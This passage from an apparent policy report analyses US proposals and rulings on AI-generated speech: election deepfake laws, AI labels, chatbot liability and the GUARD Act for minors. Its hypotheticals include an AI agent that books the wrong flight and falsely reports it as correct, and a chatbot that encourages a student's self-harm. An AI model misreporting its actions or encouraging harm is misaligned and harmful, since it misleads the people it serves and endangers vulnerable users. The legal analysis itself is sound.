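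The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, although some senators worried about "legitimate first amendment speech", according to Donaldson. That month CDT joined EFF, FIRE and seven other groups in a new letter against it. They warned again that platforms would remove lawful speech, and added that a background actor who signs a release on set could lose control of his face and voice for years. The bill does limit such licenses to ten years and requires a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

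On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had supported it in committee. He raised free speech concerns much like CDT's, including whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI videos that Trump shares.

### Election deepfake laws in court

The NO FAKES Act would not override state laws on election-related replicas. Several states have passed such laws, and courts have reviewed some of them.

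California enacted two laws on deceptive election media in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Kohls challenged both in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X and the Babylon Bee, a satire site, brought their own suits. AB 2839 banned maliciously distributing materially deceptive media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment, starting 120 days before an election. It applied if the content was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result. Creators of parody could avoid liability by adding a label.

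Judge Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against it again in August 2025. The law's main defect was that it was too broad. Almost any effective attack on a candidate is likely to harm his electoral prospects, so the law covered a great deal of speech that was neither defamatory nor fraudulent. Mendez named counter-speech and existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement as narrower alternatives.

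California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other content after users reported it. Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the law, so he did not have to decide the First Amendment question or look for narrower means. The NO FAKES Act would not have this defect, because Congress can make exceptions to Section 230.

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The act defined political advertisements broadly enough to include any communication that identifies a candidate and supports or opposes their election. It prohibited people from distributing realistic fabrications in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The rule applied from February of each election year through the general election, and violators faced criminal penalties and lawsuits.

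Park found the act too broad for strict scrutiny and too vague. Extracts from her order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* show that both problems came largely from the word "risk". Defamation and fraud usually require actual harm, but a speaker could violate Act 191 without affecting any votes. Speakers had to guess how officials would assess the risk, and officials could assess it according to their own politics. A comedian who wanted to post a fake speech by the governor could not have reliably known whether it was legal.

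The order lists several narrower options. Hawaii could answer false videos with accurate information, teach voters to recognize fabrications, or enforce its existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The challengers also suggested limiting the right to sue to candidates who were actually harmed by unprotected false speech. Hawaii's own expert agreed that education would help and objected mainly that it would cost more. Park said this was not a good enough reason to restrict speech.

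Her ruling depended partly on how poorly Hawaii defended the law. The state offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate, and conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation. The act's legislative history didn't show whether lawmakers had considered alternatives. A state with a better record and a narrower law might do better, particularly if the law covered only the last few days before a vote, because counter-speech is much less useful when a fake confession appears the night before the polls open. But Hawaii could hardly use that argument to defend a ban lasting about nine months.

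The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that supports stronger campaign rules, defends laws on election deepfakes because voters need to know what is real to make an informed choice. It supports labeling AI-made political ads and limiting deceptive ones. Its argument is appealing because, like Ruane's, it starts from the interests of listeners. Its best legal support is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a requirement that political ads say who paid for them. That makes the Center's case stronger for labels than for bans. A ban also takes away material that some voters want to see, including satire they understand.

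### When can the state require a label?

Ruane has said little in public about mandatory AI labels or watermarks. The July 2025 letter focuses on removal and does not discuss them. Her argument about users' rights could support or oppose mandatory labels, because a label gives people information about what they are looking at but also lets the state put its own words into someone else's message.

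A label law can go wrong by covering harmless uses of AI. A documentary maker might use AI to remove traffic noise from a real interview, and a law that required an "AI-generated" label on the film would lead viewers to doubt genuine footage. The law would be easier to defend if it applied only to realistic scenes of events that never happened, though it would still cover parodies that fool nobody.

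A label requirement can also fail in court because the label is too large. California required the label on a parody video to be as large as the largest text in the video. Kohls showed that this would fill his whole screen, and Mendez thought that unreasonable. But in 2024 he left in place a milder rule for audio that required the creator to include a spoken disclosure. Hawaii made a similar mistake by requiring a label throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text, along with a citation to the original source of any edited material. A large notice saying that the events shown never happened can ruin deadpan satire.

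A short factual label on a commercial product has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. If a clothing company uses an AI-generated model in an advertisement, a line in the corner can tell customers so and leave the rest of the ad intact. The same words on a candidate's video would interfere with political speech, and courts would probably require much more justification. Hidden watermarks, which software can detect but viewers cannot see, take up no visible space. They could still threaten anonymous speech if they recorded who made an image as well as that it was made with AI.

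Even for commercial products, nobody can be sure which test a court will use. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to disclose plain facts about their training data, such as where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Yet Judge Bernal reviewed the law under *Central Hudson* rather than the easier *Zauderer* test.

The choice of test could decide whether a label law survives. Under *Zauderer*, California could probably defend a small AI label on product images as a plain fact that helps prevent confusion. Under *Central Hudson*, it would have to show that the label reduces confusion, which would be difficult if customers ignored it or assumed every unlabeled image was real. xAI's appeal in the AB 2013 case may settle which test applies to disclosures by developers. It is less likely to help a state that wants to require labels on political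 parodies, because the person posting a parody isn't selling anything.

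## Which AI rules do Ruane and CDT accept?

At the September briefing, Ruane said the First Amendment has never been absolute, then listed open questions without naming any laws she would support. According to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy transcript, she asked when a chatbot's information should lead to liability for harm, which company should be liable, and how existing civil rights laws apply. She also asked what happens when an AI agent, a system that can take actions for its user, buys the wrong airline ticket.

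CDT's texts are more helpful on how lawmakers should write rules for AI. The coalition letter against the NO FAKES Act advises lawmakers to rely on existing law first and legislate only for the gaps. In her testimony on child safety, Ruane adds that a rule should name a specific harm. This summarizes what CDT has argued in different places, and the wording is not CDT's own.

### What counts as a narrow rule?

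In their *Garcia* brief, CDT and EFF contrast "narrowly tailored proposals" with "sweeping regulatory regimes" such as the NO FAKES Act. Their example of a narrow proposal is S. 3897, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill to give election officials money and guidelines for dealing with AI. A county clerk might use this help to recognize a fake message in a cloned voice that claims to come from her office, and put out a correction.

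As they describe it, though, S. 3897 restricts no private speech, so it hardly raises a First Amendment question and does little to show which restrictions CDT would accept.

In House testimony in December 2025, Ruane compared two versions of a restriction. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would have made platforms responsible for preventing harm to minors. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, she said that platforms would have to guess which content is harmful, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would judge their guesses. She thought they might hide material about LGBTQ topics, climate change or wars to be safe. The House draft limited the duty mostly to content that was already illegal. Ruane said this was "moving in the right direction", which is short of an endorsement.

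Representative Kim Schrier, a pediatrician, called the House draft, with its narrower duty, "toothless", and more than 400 organizations had asked Congress to pass the Senate version. The House approved a package of child safety measures in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act in August, but *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

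Ruane accepts some limits on what a chatbot can say. When Representative Robin Kelly asked how to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating children, Ruane said chatbots should not be allowed to present themselves as mental health professionals without a license. This rule fits CDT's approach. Someone who believes she is talking to a licensed therapist may not look for a real one, and a false claim to a license is close to fraud. The rule would also leave chatbots free to discuss depression.

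Kelly had also mentioned an Illinois law that goes further and prohibits using AI for direct therapy, such as writing treatment plans. Ruane defended states' freedom to work on such laws but did not say whether she thought Illinois had prohibited the right uses.

Ruane also said nobody should profit from "nudification" apps. Representative Kat Cammack had described boys in Florida who used one on pictures of their 12-year-old classmates. Making sexual images of real people without their consent clearly harms them, but the wording of a ban still matters, as the lawsuit over Minnesota's ban shows.

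Ruane's first recommendation to the subcommittee was a general consumer privacy law. She called generative AI services "data vacuums" and worried about the private things children type into them. The free speech advantage of privacy rules is that they can limit what a company does with a teenager's chat logs without limiting what the chatbot may discuss with him.

Ruane also wants strong enforcement. The FTC had recently fined Disney $10 million over children's privacy, and she called this "a rounding error" for a company worth $200 billion. She also asked Congress to let families sue under any child safety laws it passes. Paul Lekas, the trade association witness, objected that such suits often go ahead without any showing of harm.

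That request is hard to reconcile with CDT's warnings about the NO FAKES Act, which the groups feared would lead platforms to remove lawful speech to avoid being sued. Private lawsuits are less worrying under a privacy law than under a law about harmful content, because a company can protect itself from privacy suits by collecting less data, while its safest response to a content law is to take content down.

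### Who should pay when a chatbot causes harm?

CDT and EFF accept in their brief that protecting chatbot output would not rule out liability. Ruane's testimony suggests that she expects liability to come at least partly from state tort law, consumer protection law and product liability claims. She objected that the House bills could eliminate these by overriding any state law that "relates to" their subject. She preferred to override only state laws that conflict with the federal one.

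Ruane has not said how courts should divide responsibility among companies. Suppose a student tells a tutoring app that she plans to hurt herself, and the app encourages her. One company trained the model, the tutoring company built the app and instructed the model always to be supportive, and a third company supplied a filter that should have caught talk of suicide. The model's developer looks most responsible if it knew the model tended to go along with such plans, while the tutoring company looks most responsible if its instructions caused the response. If the filter had stopped working, the student's family might have a claim against its supplier.

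Courts can deal with much of this under negligence law by asking what each company knew and what it could reasonably have prevented. The First Amendment problem comes from how companies would try to avoid liability. A developer liable for every deployer's mistakes might stop its model from discussing suicide at all. Students writing about *Hamlet* and people trying to help a friend would then lose access to lawful information.

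These questions all concern systems that people already use. Neither Ruane's House testimony nor her opening remarks at the briefing dealt with pre-release government approval of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

Civil rights law raises a similar problem. If a landlord's chatbot turns away applicants because they have children, the landlord has discriminated in housing, and it should not matter that software wrote the message. It would be different if a state used its civil rights law to stop a chatbot from writing dialogue for a bigoted character in a novel. In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court did not let Massachusetts use its antidiscrimination law to make parade organizers include a gay group's message. Ruane asked whether existing civil rights laws need adjusting for AI but did not answer.

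### When an AI agent buys the wrong ticket

Ruane's airline example is useful because the agent both speaks and acts. A traveler might ask for a Friday flight to Portland, Oregon. The agent might compare fares and recommend one, but then buy a ticket to Portland, Maine, and report that the trip to Oregon is booked.

Ruane's argument about listeners applies to the comparison and the recommendation because both are information. If a state forbade agents to mention an airline whose owner had criticized the governor, it would be interfering with what travelers can find out.

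The purchase is an act, even though the agent makes it by sending text to the airline's website. People also make contracts with words, and nobody thinks the First Amendment excuses them from paying. Under contract law, a court may ask whether the traveler authorized this purchase and what she agreed to when she signed up for the agent. Under consumer protection law, it may ask whether the company misled her about the agent's reliability. These questions would be the same if the agent had bought the wrong vacuum cleaner, so a court could answer them without approving or disapproving of any idea.

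The agent's false report is harder to classify because it consists of words. But a court could treat it as an ordinary misstatement that cost a customer money, for example if she believed it and so missed a refund deadline.

The distinction works less well when the agent's act is itself speech, such as emailing a senator for its user or posting a restaurant review. A state could easily defend a law requiring agents to get the user's confirmation before they spend money. But if the law required confirmation only before they post about politics, it would single out a subject, and the state would have to justify it under strict scrutiny. Ruane asked what, "if anything", the First Amendment has to do with the wrong ticket, which suggests that she doubts it has much bearing on purchases.

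### The GUARD Act and chatbots for minors

Chatbots for minors are a harder test of CDT's approach. The harm can be as serious as a child's death, but the proposed remedies would also restrict a lot of ordinary conversation.

The GUARD Act, a bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Hawley's revised text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show persistent affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or play a persistent character while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The *Game of Thrones* character in *Garcia* would almost certainly qualify.

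Companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts until the users proved they were adults. Users could do this with a government ID, or through a bank or app store that had already checked one. Typing in a birth date would not be enough, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000.

The bill would also create two crimes, with fines of up to $250,000 per offense. One covers companies that offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers chatbots that push minors toward suicide, self-injury or violence. All chatbots would have to tell users that they are not human, and none could claim to be a licensed professional.

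One answer to Ruane's question about responsibility is in the bill, which places its duties on whoever offers the chatbot to consumers, even if that company hires another firm to check ages. A developer that only supplies the underlying model to other businesses would probably have no duties under the bill.

Supporters of the GUARD Act argue that AI companions exploit children's emotional immaturity and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm. Senator Blumenthal called the bill "a matter of life or death", according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. Parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after using chatbots watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*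 (2026), from Hawley's office.

Representatives Foushee and Moore introduced a companion bill in the House the same day, Foushee's office announced in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Senate bill was then ready for the full chamber, Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, but it does not appear to have had a floor vote since.

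Critics say the bill violates the First Amendment. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF says the bill is unlikely to survive in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral. Before the committee vote, the R Street Institute, another think tank, made a similar argument in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* about an earlier version that required age checks for chatbots in general. EFF warns that a student might have to show ID to get help with homework.

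Hawley's revised text addresses part of that complaint, because it requires age checks only for companions. But the definition of a companion is still unclear in borderline cases. A student using a general chatbot for algebra might mention that her parents are divorcing, and a sympathetic reply could look like an emotional interaction. Since each violation could cost $250,000, a cautious company might bar minors altogether.

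The bill's defenders can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 ruling on Texas's age checks for pornography sites. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that its reasoning applies well beyond pornography. But Texas was keeping minors away from material they had no constitutional right to see. Most of what a companion chatbot says to a teenager is lawful for him to read, including a chat with a bot that plays Abraham Lincoln, so *Brown*, the violent video game case, seems the closer precedent.

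If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would also ask why Congress had not tried something milder. At the December hearing, Representative Yvette Clarke described a New York law that requires companions to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, detect signs of self-harm, and direct users to crisis services. The government would need evidence that such measures do not protect children well enough. Still, ITIF may be too confident in its prediction, since appeals courts have recently sided with Florida and Ohio over laws restricting minors' use of social media.

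Ruane did not discuss the GUARD Act at the hearing, and the critics' objections are not hers. Her testimony suggests she would dislike the ban, since she said a narrow duty of care was preferable to "flatly banning minors from accessing critical speech services like social media". Companions may be less important to teenagers than social media, but the ban has no exception for minors whose parents consent. CDT's research found that parents and teens preferred that parents declare a child's age.

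She would probably find the age checks inadequate too. She told Congress that any such requirement should come with the strongest privacy protections, including limits on data collection and prompt deletion. The bill limits collection and prohibits companies from selling or sharing the data, but it lets them keep the data for as long as they reasonably need it to comply, and it requires repeated checks. Ruane also warned that some age checks work less well for people who aren't white, and the bill does not address that problem.

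Other parts of the bill are closer to her position. It would leave state laws in force if they protect users at least as well as it does, and its rule against posing as a licensed professional matches what she told Kelly. Its two crimes also fit CDT's approach because they are limited to specific harms and require at least recklessness. However, a developer may know that its model will occasionally produce terrible answers despite its precautions, and the bill does not explain when continuing to offer the model becomes reckless.

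### Who decides what is harmful?

CDT's approach depends on being able to tell harm from content that officials dislike, but Ruane gave the subcommittee a reason to doubt that this is always possible. She said badly enforced laws can become "weapons to be used by the powerful against the powerless". She also said the FTC was losing its independence and had shown it was willing to target groups it disfavors, including transgender people and their families. Such an agency could decide that a chatbot harms a teenager by answering his questions about gender.

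Tying the duty to already illegal content leaves officials less room for this, which is the best argument for the House draft. But the draft leaves out some of the behavior that worries parents most. It is probably legal for a chatbot to tell a lonely 14-year-old that it loves him, or that it understands him better than his friends do. A law covering those messages would have to describe them, and CDT would then have to decide whether the description was narrow enough.

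The danger remains even under existing law. An official could call a chatbot's political answers a deceptive business practice and investigate the company under an ordinary consumer protection law. Missouri's attorney general demanded documents over the Trump ranking without a new AI statute.

Representative Gus Bilirakis, who wrote the House draft, said it would withstand legal challenges because it focused on design features. Ruane supports some design rules. She suggested that Congress encourage "speed bumps" before unknown adults can contact children online, and these would apply regardless of what the adult wanted to say.

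The GUARD Act's ban is different, though its supporters could call an affectionate personality a design feature. To decide whether a chatbot is a companion, a regulator may have to read its replies and judge whether they suggest affection. A company could comply by making the chatbot colder, which would change what it says to a teenager who tells it his grandmother just died.
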